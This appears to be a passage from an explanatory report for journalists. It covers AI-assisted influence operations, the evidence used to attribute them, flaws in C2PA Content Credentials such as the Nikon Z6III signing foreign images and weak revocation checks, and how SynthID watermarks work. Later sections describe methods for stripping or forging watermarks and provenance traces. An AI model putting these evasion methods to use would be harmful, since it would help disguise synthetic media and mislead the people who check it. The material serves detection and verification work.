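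The most successful deception OpenAI found in those reports did not depend on synthetic media. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the operators' account. In May 2026, they emailed schools from an address that purported to belong to the education authority in Lima, Peru. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs.

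NPR found a Peruvian news report of one such event. A Polish report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

A photograph of that event would have been genuine. A watermark detector would have found nothing in it, and a signed record of when and where someone took it could have been correct. The only forgery was the email that caused the event, and a reporter would have had to ask the school why it was honouring Bandera to find out about it.

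OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence campaigns spread, the highest rating it has given to any operation it has disrupted. The rating reflects the politician's response, not how many people saw the story or changed their minds.

The operators wrote their reports for their superiors and presumably did not expect OpenAI's investigators to read them, so the reports are fairly convincing evidence of what the operators were trying to do. They are poor evidence of what the operators achieved, because the operators had reason to exaggerate their results and OpenAI found them taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for independent signs of success, such as the articles in the Peruvian and Polish press. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI to save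 themselves work and that this "helped get them caught".

The Iranian operation was closer to the Blanchard case. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and draft pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. NBC News found at least 21 of them in the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, under four of the names. Each editor saw only the pitches sent to their own publication, but OpenAI could see that the same group of accounts was behind all seven journalists. OpenAI thought the operators might be a firm working for hire, but could not identify them.

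### Who can check the evidence

Investigators use several kinds of evidence to connect an influence operation to the people running it, and some of it is open to anyone.

| Evidence | Example | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Several fake news sites on the same servers | Anyone can look up many domain and server records, but only the hosting company knows its customer |
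| Account records | Dark Clark's prompts and VPN connections | OpenAI, and any authority that obtains the records |
| Reused material | The Burke Institute's copied articles | Anyone who finds the originals |
| Working patterns | Similar videos, posting routines and language mistakes | Outsiders can study what is public; platforms can also see logins |
| Money | Salaries at the Social Research Center | Banks, payment companies and recipients; outsiders usually need a leak or a willing witness |

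Outside investigators can learn a lot about a campaign from its infrastructure. In *Inside Doppelganger*, Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024) investigated another Russian campaign, whose operators cloned the websites of Western news outlets, and found that European companies were helping to keep it online. But a hosting company may have thousands of customers and need not know what each of them is doing. A shared server is weak evidence by itself that two sites have the same owner, but it is a reason to look for other connections between them.

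Working patterns are better evidence that items belong together than evidence of who made them. ISD identified Overload posts from features such as the accounts' creation dates, AI voiceovers, stolen logos, QR codes and contact with suspected bot networks. These features are publicly known, so another group could imitate them to put the blame on Russia. Recorded Future saw overlaps in technique and audience between Overload and Doppelganger, and concluded only that the two likely have organisational or operational similarities.

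Researchers also mean different things when they call Overload Russian. CheckFirst initially described the operation as "pro-Russian", which identifies the side its content favours. By the third report, the description was "Kremlin-linked". Meyer writes that Russia is spreading the material, which assigns responsibility to a state.

The Burke Institute's website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be unlikely to make this mistake, so the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language. Any reader could have noticed the mistake, but connecting the institute's promotion to people in Russia required OpenAI's account records. Even OpenAI could not determine how those people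 were related to a handful of real individuals in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

OpenAI was less certain which organisation was behind Dark Clark. It saw possible connections to Politology, also known as La Compania, which reportedly succeeded the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. They had also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

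The claims of credit are weak evidence, because these operators also claimed things they had not done. They may have belonged to Politology or passed off its work as their own, much as Frelon did with the Velvet Sundown. OpenAI left the question open, but a month later BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи* told Ukrainian readers that the researchers had said Politology ran the campaign.

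Financial records might settle the question. Lautman reports that leaked documents published in February 2026 showed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, taking over Politology, and that investigators named two companies allegedly used to hide its funding. In July, another research group found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but did not establish a connection to Dark Clark. OpenAI could in principle compare those invoices with the payment records of the accounts it banned, but nobody outside the company can do this without its help. Journalists may find it easier to get evidence from the centre's former employees, who could have contracts, records of bank transfers and messages from Mia Clark.

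Outside investigators can sometimes correct an AI company's assessment. In October 2024, OpenAI gave an earlier operation a middling impact rating, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and independent researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged. OpenAI knew more about what the operators typed, but anyone could investigate what happened afterwards.

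Government evidence raises a similar problem of trust. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence used Russian campaigns to test a framework for attributing influence operations. It drew mainly on data from Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications. Ukraine has unusually good access to this material and an obvious interest in how others interpret it.

### The argument over exposure

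Some researchers fear that publicity helps the operators. More than 250 fact-checks mentioning Overload's false stories appeared in the months before CheckFirst's first report, and Cybersecurity Help argues that they inadvertently spread the stories further. A debunk may well reach more people than a fake that had hardly any audience. Exposure has not stopped the campaign. CheckFirst's chief technology officer said in September 2024 that the operators "were not discouraged", and they produced hundreds more fakes over the following months. Dark Clark's operators boasted to their superiors about getting stories into the press, and Overload's operators may well count a debunk as press coverage.

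However, the number of fact-checks does not show how many readers first saw a false claim in a fact-check, or how many believed it afterwards. Overload's later growth is also weak evidence that publicity helped it grow, since cheap AI tools became available over the same period.

The best evidence that exposing the operation helps comes from the fact-checkers it targeted. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, fact-checkers in Southeast Europe report that the campaign continued but had much less effect on them, because they had learned to recognise it and improved their digital security. This is their own assessment, not a controlled comparison, but they are well placed to know how much of their time the emails took up. Editors might also benefit from warnings about front organisations. Across 30 covert operations, OpenAI found that those that placed material in real news outlets tended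 to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts.

The two sets of evidence are compatible because they mostly concern different kinds of publicity. SEE Check's experience supports telling likely targets how the scheme works, which doesn't require repeating a false story. The 250 fact-checks are a reason to hesitate before debunking each story in public. One fact-checker told The New Arab that their outlet concentrates on claims that reach many people and could unsettle them. This rule gives readers a correction when they are likely to need one, and would leave most of Overload's output unmentioned.

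The Peruvian story was already in the press, so silence would not have contained it. Reporters could have corrected the story immediately only if a school had shown them the email and the education authority had disowned it. OpenAI's explanation came about five months after the operators said they had sent the email.

Investigating foreign campaigns also takes fact-checkers' time away from other falsehoods. In the Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt*, editors with long experience of elections advise colleagues to judge Russian interference realistically, because domestic politicians and activists often produce the most viral and damaging falsehoods. An editor who assigns a reporter to every Overload email uses up the newsroom's time, as the operators intended, even if nothing is published.

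## Content Credentials and the Nikon camera that signed a false picture

When Operation Overload puts a broadcaster's logo on a fabricated video, viewers who want to check it have to search the broadcaster's website or ask its editors. Content Credentials could let viewers check the file itself for the broadcaster's signature, and could also help show which camera took a photograph. But in September 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it had not taken, and in April 2026 security researchers reported flaws in the Content Credentials standard.

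### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a press photographer catches the mayor and the builder shaking hands on the route of the bypass, using a camera that supports Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes the parts of the record, which come together in six steps:

1. The camera captures the scene and turns the sensor data into an image file.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters derived from the file's bytes. Changing one byte gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.
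3. It writes a set of statements, known as assertions. Every manifest needs at least two. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other is the hard binding, which contains the hash and so ties the manifest to this particular file.
4. It connects the assertions in a structure called a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number held in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the private key can produce it.
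5. The photographer crops the picture in editing software. The old hash no longer fits, so the software computes a new one, writes a second manifest and signs it with its own key. It also checks the camera's manifest, and lists the original picture as an "ingredient" together with the result of that check.
6. A reader uploads the picture to a validator, which is software that checks credentials. The validator recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks up the signer's certificate.

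A certificate connects a public key to its holder and is issued by a certificate authority. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a banking website belongs to the bank. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "Valid" means the record and the file are intact, but the signer may not be on the trust list. "Trusted" means they are intact and the signer is on the list. A "Valid" result alone does little to identify the signer, because a forger could get one with a certificate he issued to himself.

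Anyone viewing the cropped photograph also has to trust the editing software. A validator can still check the camera's signature on the first manifest, but it no longer has the original pixels to compare with the first hash, so it relies on the software's record that the two matched.

Certificates expire, so the standard also provides for timestamps. A trusted timestamping authority confirms that the signed record existed at a certain time, so validators can still accept it after the certificate expires. An offline camera cannot contact the authority, but someone can add a timestamp later, before the certificate expires.

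If the manifest goes missing, a soft binding may help find a stored copy in an online database. A soft binding is either a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's content without adding anything to it, or an invisible watermark containing an identifier. Similar pictures can have matching fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review the matches. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports the more serious problem that attackers can craft content that matches someone else's soft binding and so acquires the history linked to it.

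None of this names the photographer or the newspaper, because under C2PA's current rules only cameras and software sign manifests. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, defines the optional identity statement, which needs a second certificate.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the record has not changed since someone signed it with a particular key. If the hash also matches, the parts of the file it covers have not changed either. C2PA says that credentials do not establish whether the statements in the record are true.

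A camera's signature on the handshake photograph would not show whether the two men were posing for a joke or were actors. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen, and the signature will correctly show that the camera took the picture. Sony says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* can tell a three-dimensional subject from an image on a display. That should make photographs of screens harder to pass off as real scenes, but it would not catch a staged handshake, which is also three-dimensional.

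The signature also does not prove that the key holder made the work. Someone can remove the manifest from another person's picture and sign a new one, which security researchers call a re-signing attack. Pete, the man who claimed to have faked the video of the mayor, could download the video, sign it and send the paper a file with a valid credential. The credential would show only that he had a copy of the video and a signing tool.

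### How the Nikon flaw came to light

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new firmware (built-in software) for its Z6III camera. The update made the Z6III the first Nikon product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which was aimed mainly at media organisations and creators. Photographers applied for a certificate through the company's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and loaded it onto their cameras. Nikon (2025) said this would let them "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

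A week later, Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) carried a report from the photographer Adam Horshack. He had previously used the camera's multiple-exposure feature, which blends several exposures into one picture, to display custom composition grids. He found that the feature would accept an image file from a different camera, and that the Z6III then signed the result as its own photograph. His test picture, which read "Hacked by Horshack", came from a second Z6III that had no certificate, and a public validator accepted the signed version.

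Horshack warned that the same flaw would let the camera sign AI-generated images, and later that month he proved it with a picture of a pug flying an airliner, which he had made with Google's Gemini. The camera signed a digital copy of the picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) stresses that Horshack did not photograph it on a screen.

Horshack noted that he had not broken the cryptography. The signature on the pug picture was genuine, and the record had not changed since the camera signed it, but the statement about where the picture came from was false. Lingo Telecom's signatures on the fake Biden calls had the same defect. Nikon seems to have foreseen part of the danger, because it said in its launch announcement that the camera would not embed provenance information in pictures edited in-camera, but it apparently did not count blending exposures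 as editing.

Better protection for Nikon's key would not have been enough to prevent this forgery, because nobody stole the key. Young and colleagues argue that conventional offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence provenance, and that makers should build secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware, into their devices. An enclave would have prevented this forgery only if it had also checked that the image came from the camera's own sensor.

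### The revoked certificates and the honest pictures

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, which stopped photographers from loading new certificates. PetaPixel reported that cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures until they next connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which removed it. An owner could therefore continue to sign forged pictures by keeping the camera offline.

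Later in September, Nikon emailed everyone who had registered to say it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued between the launch and the suspension, not just Horshack's. In the email, which Nikon Rumors reprinted in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, Nikon told photographers that the credentials on pictures they had already taken "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

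Honest photographers therefore lost their credentials along with any forgers. This was harsh but hard to avoid. When a key is stolen on a known date, trusted timestamps can help separate signatures made before the theft from those made after it. The Z6III had the flaw from the day it could first sign, so there was no safe period. Revocation is not evidence that any particular picture is false, and a photographer can still support a picture with the raw file, neighbouring frames or a witness.

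Revoking a certificate only works if validators check for revocation, and the available ones did not by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make the check standard, and said that Nikon had done "everything they possibly could". PetaPixel reported in September that Nikon had already revoked the certificates, but Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November. Months later, they found that Adobe's validator still accepted the Z6III's signature on an AI image. Another validator, Verifieddit, rejected it, but neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

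Nikon promised to announce the service's return on the Imaging Cloud website, but no announcement was known by early December 2026. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists the changes in an October update, none of which concerns C2PA.

### The formal analysis of April 2026

Golaszewski and colleagues examined the whole standard. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, runs an online photo-analysis service and, according to UMBC (2026), has been evaluating C2PA since 2021.

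They studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, through which C2PA approves products. They also did the first formal-methods analysis of the core protocols, in which researchers model the messages and keys mathematically, give an imaginary attacker defined powers, and work out whether the attacker can defeat a stated security goal. They included the timestamping protocol because two sound protocols can become unsafe when combined badly.

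C2PA claims two security goals for its standard, and the researchers added three that they consider essential. They concluded that the standard met none of the five.

| Goal | Set by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Validators detect changes to the manifest | C2PA | They may accept a new manifest signed with a revoked key |
| Validators detect changes to the protected parts of the file | C2PA | An attacker can alter the file and sign it again with a revoked key |
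| The signing tool and the validator agree on the time | The researchers | An attacker can replace the timestamp |
| Validators agree with one another | The researchers | Approved validators sometimes contradict each other |
| Validators detect changes to any part of the file | The researchers | Some parts of the file can be left out of the hash |

**Revocation checking** is the most damaging weakness, and the researchers say it defeats all five goals. C2PA made it optional for validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked, in order to protect privacy. The specification allows them to check only by querying the certificate authority about that particular certificate. The researchers prefer that validators download a full list of revoked certificates, which they say is better for privacy. C2PA also recommends that signing tools store the certificate's status in the manifest, but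 this would not have exposed the pug picture, because Nikon's certificates were in good standing when the cameras used them.

**Timestamps** are vulnerable because the signed data doesn't refer to them. An attacker can replace the timestamp on a signature without validators detecting the change. A properly run timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so the easiest deception is probably to make an old picture look recent, which could help someone pass off footage of one war as footage of another.

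**Excluded data** can be changed after a file is signed. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location out of the hash, apparently so that photographers can delete it later for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. C2PA had written in 2025 that "any changes to the asset will invalidate the Manifest", which is wrong for data that the hash does not cover. The researchers suggest additional signatures to allow deletions without leaving the data unprotected.

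Some credentials also stopped working without any attack. An image from a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers point out that federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

Some credentials are still useful despite these findings. The researchers regard the underlying cryptography as well tested, and a forger without a usable key or a faulty camera still cannot produce a trusted signature. Repainting a face in a signed photograph still breaks the hash. A credential is much less dependable against a forger who has a compromised key, the kind a newsroom most needs to worry about. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

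### How far the findings apply now

The formal model covers version 2.2 of the specification, but the researchers report that the vulnerabilities affect all versions up to 2.4, the current one. Version 2.3, from January 2026, included some of their suggestions, as did the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

IPTC, which promotes Content Credentials in the news industry, wrote in July 2026 that recent versions had dealt with the problems in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. But this does not answer the researchers' objection, because an attacker can still replace a required timestamp unless the signed data also refers to the original timestamp.

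C2PA has published no known reply to the analysis. It had stated its general position in September 2025, defending its use of certificates as established practice and describing credentials as one aid among several, alongside fact-checking and media literacy. It also said that a product works as intended only if it follows the specification correctly. This is a fair defence against the Nikon forgery, since nothing in the standard required the camera to sign another camera's picture, but a poor defence of validators that ignore revoked certificates, because the specification allows them to.

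C2PA describes its conformance programme as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that approval rests largely on what companies report about themselves, and that nobody examines how the product works or reads its source code. C2PA publishes security requirements for tools that create credentials, but the researchers found none for validators. Fifty-four products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026.

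Young and colleagues report that, since version 2.3, a signing certificate can show how secure a camera or other signing device is, so a validator could mark pictures from poorly protected devices as less trustworthy. This will help only if the assessment is accurate and validators display it clearly.

### Why a missing credential proves little

Most people still take photographs with equipment that adds no credentials, or use software that removes them. A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file without the manifest. Platforms often remove the metadata, and a photographer may delete it herself because a record of when and where she stood could put her or the people in the picture at risk.

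Removing a manifest is also allowed. IPTC calls the metadata "removable by design" because many programs strip metadata for legitimate reasons. C2PA states that its system offers no protection against complete removal. Forgers can therefore delete the record that identifies their image as AI-generated, and a validator can't distinguish the result from an ordinary photograph taken with an old phone.

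A missing credential is usually not evidence of fakery, because most genuine pictures currently lack one. Still, C2PA advises people to treat files with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". This is sensible general advice about unfamiliar pictures, but it groups together two different results. An invalid credential shows that something has gone wrong with a particular record, although the cause may be as innocent as an expired certificate.

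IPTC hopes that the absence of credentials will eventually be enough to suggest that content may not be trustworthy. This could cause harm if it happens before almost everyone has the technology. Witnesses with cheap phones would have to explain why their pictures lack a signature, whereas a government press office could sign everything it issued. Young and colleagues also want the industry to prevent people from discrediting authentic media that has no provenance. If the mayor really did make a deal with the builder, he could gain a liar's dividend by pointing out that the recording has no credential.

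### Publishers that sign their own work

Content Credentials are probably most useful when a publisher signs what it issues. The publisher then only has to confirm that the file is its own, which it is in a good position to know, and doesn't have to prove that the scene was real.

France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, signs its daily news broadcast. IPTC keeps a Verified News Publishers List of organisations it has confirmed are news publishers, without judging the quality of their journalism. It recommends that newsrooms sign the manifest with an approved tool and add an identity statement. Anyone who finds the video on another site can check the signatures on both the manifest and the identity statement if the credentials are still attached.

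An Overload operator can copy a broadcaster's logo in seconds but cannot produce the broadcaster's signature without its key. So if a suspicious video has a trusted identity statement from France Télévisions, and the broadcaster still controls its key, an editor can be confident that the broadcaster issued it. Signatures also help when someone dismisses a real report as fake or an activist re-edits an interview, because the broadcaster can produce the signed original for anyone to compare.

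Publisher signing is much better at confirming genuine reports than at exposing imitations, at least until platforms preserve the records and viewers learn to expect them. Overload's fakes would have no credential, but neither would most genuine clips that viewers have downloaded and reposted, so the editor would still have to check with the broadcaster. A soft binding might recover the manifest of a real clip, but would find nothing for an invented one.

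Most viewers cannot see the records yet because, according to IPTC, they generally need a browser extension or a site such as LinkedIn that displays an icon. An identity certificate costs publishers from hundreds to a few thousand dollars or euros a year, but most of the expense comes from fitting the signing into a newsroom's systems. In July 2026, IPTC knew of only one approved commercial product with built-in support for its recommended method. Participants at a June event described in Tech Policy Press' *what it now takes to establish a fact* also found the standard difficult to implement successfully.

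Newsrooms also have to protect the people who supply their pictures. The standard permits removing sensitive details from a credential, but few tools do this well. IPTC therefore recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher deletes all earlier credentials and adds a new manifest with only the information it will vouch for. A photographer in a dangerous place can then prove her identity to an editor without revealing it to the public. Readers lose the camera's record and must instead trust the editor's checks, much as they do when a reporter relies on an anonymous source.

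A publisher's stolen key would be more dangerous than one faulty camera, because the thief could publish false reports in the publisher's name. The publisher would revoke the certificate as soon as it noticed the theft, but if validators handled the revocation as some handled Nikon's, they would keep accepting the forgeries. Reliable revocation checks therefore matter at least as much to publishers as to camera makers.

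A publisher can also be wrong about its own material. If Wired had signed Margaux Blanchard's article about weddings in Minecraft, a validator would have accepted the signature as genuine. The signature would have proved that Wired published the story, which nobody doubted, but it would not have shown readers that the author was invented.

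## SynthID: what an invisible watermark can show

An invisible watermark is part of the image itself, so it often survives a screenshot that loses the manifest. However, it holds much less information than a manifest, at most a short code.

### How an image gets its watermark

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the system Google DeepMind built for images. It has two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. A marked image goes through four steps:

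1. An image generator produces a picture.
2. The encoder changes the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that depends on the picture.
3. People crop, compress or repost the picture.
4. The decoder gives a copy a score, and the detector reports a watermark if the score is above a set threshold.

The encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image generator, including future ones, without needing a separate detector for each.

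Google trains the two networks together. In simplified form, the training looks for the encoder f and decoder g that

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is an image, f(x) is the marked copy, and τ is a randomly chosen edit, such as a crop. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder gives the wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". E is the average over many images and edits. The condition at the end keeps the mark invisible by limiting d, which measures how different the image and its marked copy look, to at most ε. A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect after editing, but also easier to see.

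The encoder can also hide a payload, a string of bits that might indicate which model or business customer produced the image. Google treats detecting the watermark and reading the payload as separate tasks, so a detector can report one without reading the payload.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit. They set the threshold so that about one unmarked image in a thousand would be wrongly identified as marked after severe editing. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images on average, and 99.72% when each edit was at its most severe. The next best system detected 90.62% and 83.37%. Google ran these tests itself, and they cover ordinary editing, not deliberate attacks.

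### How a text watermark shifts word choices

SynthID marks text by changing how a chatbot picks its words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. SynthID slightly adjusts those probabilities, according to Digital Trends. The detector then compares a text's word choices with the patterns expected in marked and unmarked writing.

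Suppose a model could equally well call a meeting "long" or "lengthy", and the watermark favours "lengthy". That one choice proves nothing, but hundreds of choices that match the watermark are good evidence that it is present. The method therefore works poorly on short texts, and on passages such as a famous quotation, where the model has no real choice of words. Rewriting a text also weakens the evidence, because it replaces many of the watermarked word choices.

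### How likely a chance match is

A simple calculation shows how rare accidental matches could be in theory. A generic watermark, simpler than SynthID, might consist of 256 bits, each a 0 or a 1. Its detector would read 256 bits from an image and report a watermark if at least 192 of them, or three quarters, matched the watermark.

Suppose that in an unmarked image each bit has a one-in-two chance of matching, independently of the others, like 256 tosses of a fair coin. On average, 128 bits will match. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, is √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. An unmarked image would have to land eight standard deviations above the average to pass. The exact probability is

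P(192 or more matches) = [C(256,192) + C(256,193) + … + C(256,256)] ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶,

where C(256,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. This is about one in four quadrillion, well below 10⁻¹⁴. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, Google counts a million verification requests a day. At that rate, even if every file were unmarked, this detector would give a false alarm by chance about once in 11 million years.

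The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Gowal and colleagues point out that the bits a decoder reads usually do not behave like fair coins. The bits may also not be independent, since a patch of sky or a repeated texture could affect many at once. In an extreme case, if the bits came in blocks of eight that always matched or failed together, the test would amount to 24 matches in 32 tosses, and about one unmarked image in 290 would pass.

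Gowal and colleagues prefer to measure false alarms directly, by running the decoder on a large set of unmarked images and counting how many score at least as high as the image in question. If 4 out of 9,999 do, the chance of such a high score without a watermark is about (4 + 1) ÷ (9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. This method does not treat the bits as coin tosses, but supporting a claim of one in a quadrillion would require about a quadrillion test images.

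When a detector flags a picture that seems to be real, a random match, equivalent to 256 lucky coin tosses, is therefore a very unlikely explanation. More likely, someone edited a real photograph with an AI tool that adds the watermark, someone forged the watermark, or the picture has features the decoder handles badly. Google says in the detector's FAQ that, in very rare cases, the detector can flag content that never had a watermark.

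### Who uses SynthID

Google introduced SynthID in August 2023 for a limited group of customers. By May 2025 it had marked more than 10 billion items, and by 19 May 2026 more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the number of marked images and videos passed 180 billion in October 2026. These figures show that the mark is common, but they don't measure the share of AI-generated media that carries it.

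OpenAI began adding SynthID in May 2026 to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface. On 31 July it extended the watermark to supported audio and let developers run checks from their own software. On 5 October it announced that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the European Union. InfoQ (2026) lists Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-software company ElevenLabs as other adopters.

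For over a year, Google limited its dedicated detector to selected testers. On 7 October, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that anyone could now use it. The change matters because the earlier public checks were narrower. Gemini could find only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's website could find only marks from OpenAI's, as Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

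| Company | Use of SynthID | Covered when the detector opened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video, audio and text | Yes, except text |
| OpenAI | Images since May 2026, supported audio since July | Yes |
| Nvidia | Output of its Cosmos models | Yes |
| Kakao | Output of its AI services | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | Named as an adopter in May 2026 | Not listed |
| Apple | Planned | Promised "soon" |

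The detector accepts images, video and audio. For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the mark, which helps when someone has inserted a few synthetic seconds into a real recording. Google told developers on its forum that the public has no tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models, so an editor who receives a suspicious pitch cannot use the detector to find out whether Gemini wrote it.

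Users have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google deletes each upload after giving the result but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours, according to Rijo. A reporter holding a confidential recording should consider whether the source would accept this.

### Why "not detected" does not mean "not AI"

Many AI tools do not use SynthID, so a negative result rules out very little. Maldita.es' *SynthID* (2026), a guide from a Spanish fact-checking organisation, gives Grok and Meta AI as examples. People who run freely downloadable models also have no reason to watermark their output. Some other companies have their own detectors, but Indicator found that seven of the thirteen providers it examined did not appear to offer one.

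Timing can also explain a negative result, because ChatGPT images made before May 2026 do not have the mark. Editing can damage the mark, so Google advises users to upload the best copy they can find. Gowal and colleagues write that a company may also choose not to watermark certain pictures, such as nearly uniform ones, where a mark would be hard to hide.

Suppose an editor thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or synthetic, and that half of all synthetic clips come from tools that add a mark the detector never misses. If the detector finds nothing, the probability that the clip is synthetic falls from one half to one third. This is useful, but it doesn't establish that the clip is real. The result is even weaker evidence if the suspected forger knows about watermarks and can choose a tool that doesn't add one.

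OpenAI's own checker likewise gives no definite conclusion about whether an image came from OpenAI when it finds neither a watermark nor Content Credentials. Editors would do well to be as careful and write that they "found no SynthID watermark", because "the detector found no AI" is a much larger claim.

### Removing the mark

Removing a picture's watermark hides an AI tool's involvement. A detector then gives the same result as it would for a picture from a tool that adds no mark, and investigators lose a clue that could have led them to the company with the account records.

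*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2024) presents an attack on watermarks that needs neither access to a detector nor knowledge of how the watermark works. It reports defeating seven leading methods, including semantic watermarks, which alter the image's content as the model generates it and which experts had considered especially robust. After the attack, semantic watermarks were detected at most 43% of the time. According to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the attack worked more than half the time on different AI models, including those marked with SynthID.

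Kassis and Hengartner concluded that watermarking is not a viable defence against deepfakes. This is right if a defence has to stop capable and determined forgers, but they are only part of the problem. The food-delivery hoaxer, for example, left Google's watermark in the forged badge. The attack in the study succeeded only a little more than half the time, so many attacked images would still have been detectable. The study dates from 2024, and its figures may not apply to the version of SynthID Google uses now.

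Google can improve its decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks in images that people have already downloaded. If an attacker finds a weakness in an old encoder, images from that encoder may remain vulnerable for as long as they circulate.

Opening the detector to everyone also creates a risk, because a forger can check whether an attack has worked. Google bans automated bulk checks and sets daily limits, which should slow down anyone who needs many attempts but do little to stop someone with one picture to test. The public benefit probably justifies the risk, since a detector limited to a few testers would not have helped most of the people who saw the fake whistleblower's post.

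### Forging the mark

A forged watermark can make a real recording look synthetic. Suppose the mayor in the bypass case really told the builder that the vote was settled. If an ally forged a watermark in a copy of the video and sent it to the local paper, a detector would appear to confirm the mayor's denial. Chesney and Citron's liar's dividend normally depends on general suspicion of video, but here the mayor would also have a technical result to cite. A forger could instead add a company's watermark to a shocking image from elsewhere to get the company blamed for generating it.

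In April 2026, a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID and shown how to strip its marks or insert them into other images. In *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed (2026) answered "Kind of, but not really" and reported that Google disputed the claim. AI Directory quoted a Google spokesperson as saying, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks".

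The two sides may disagree less about removal than it seems, because the developer claimed to weaken the mark in some images, which a tool can do without removing marks "systematically". The quoted sentence does not mention insertion, which would be a more serious problem for anyone trying to prove that a recording is real. Independent researchers could settle whether insertion works by trying to insert marks into a large set of new photographs and running Google's detector on them. Until someone publishes such a test, the developer's claim is a reason to be cautious about a surprising positive result, but not evidence that forged SynthID marks are common.

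A University of Edinburgh study presented in March 2026 shows that evidence of an image's origin can be easier to remove than to forge, although it did not test watermarks. Kai Yao, Marc Juárez and their colleagues studied the traces that image generators leave unintentionally, which some investigators use to identify a picture's source. They attacked 14 methods of reading these traces, using pictures from 12 generators. Attackers with full knowledge of a generator could often remove the traces more than 80% of the time, and simple attacks without such knowledge succeeded just over half the time. Forging the traces was harder, but half the generators were vulnerable to it.

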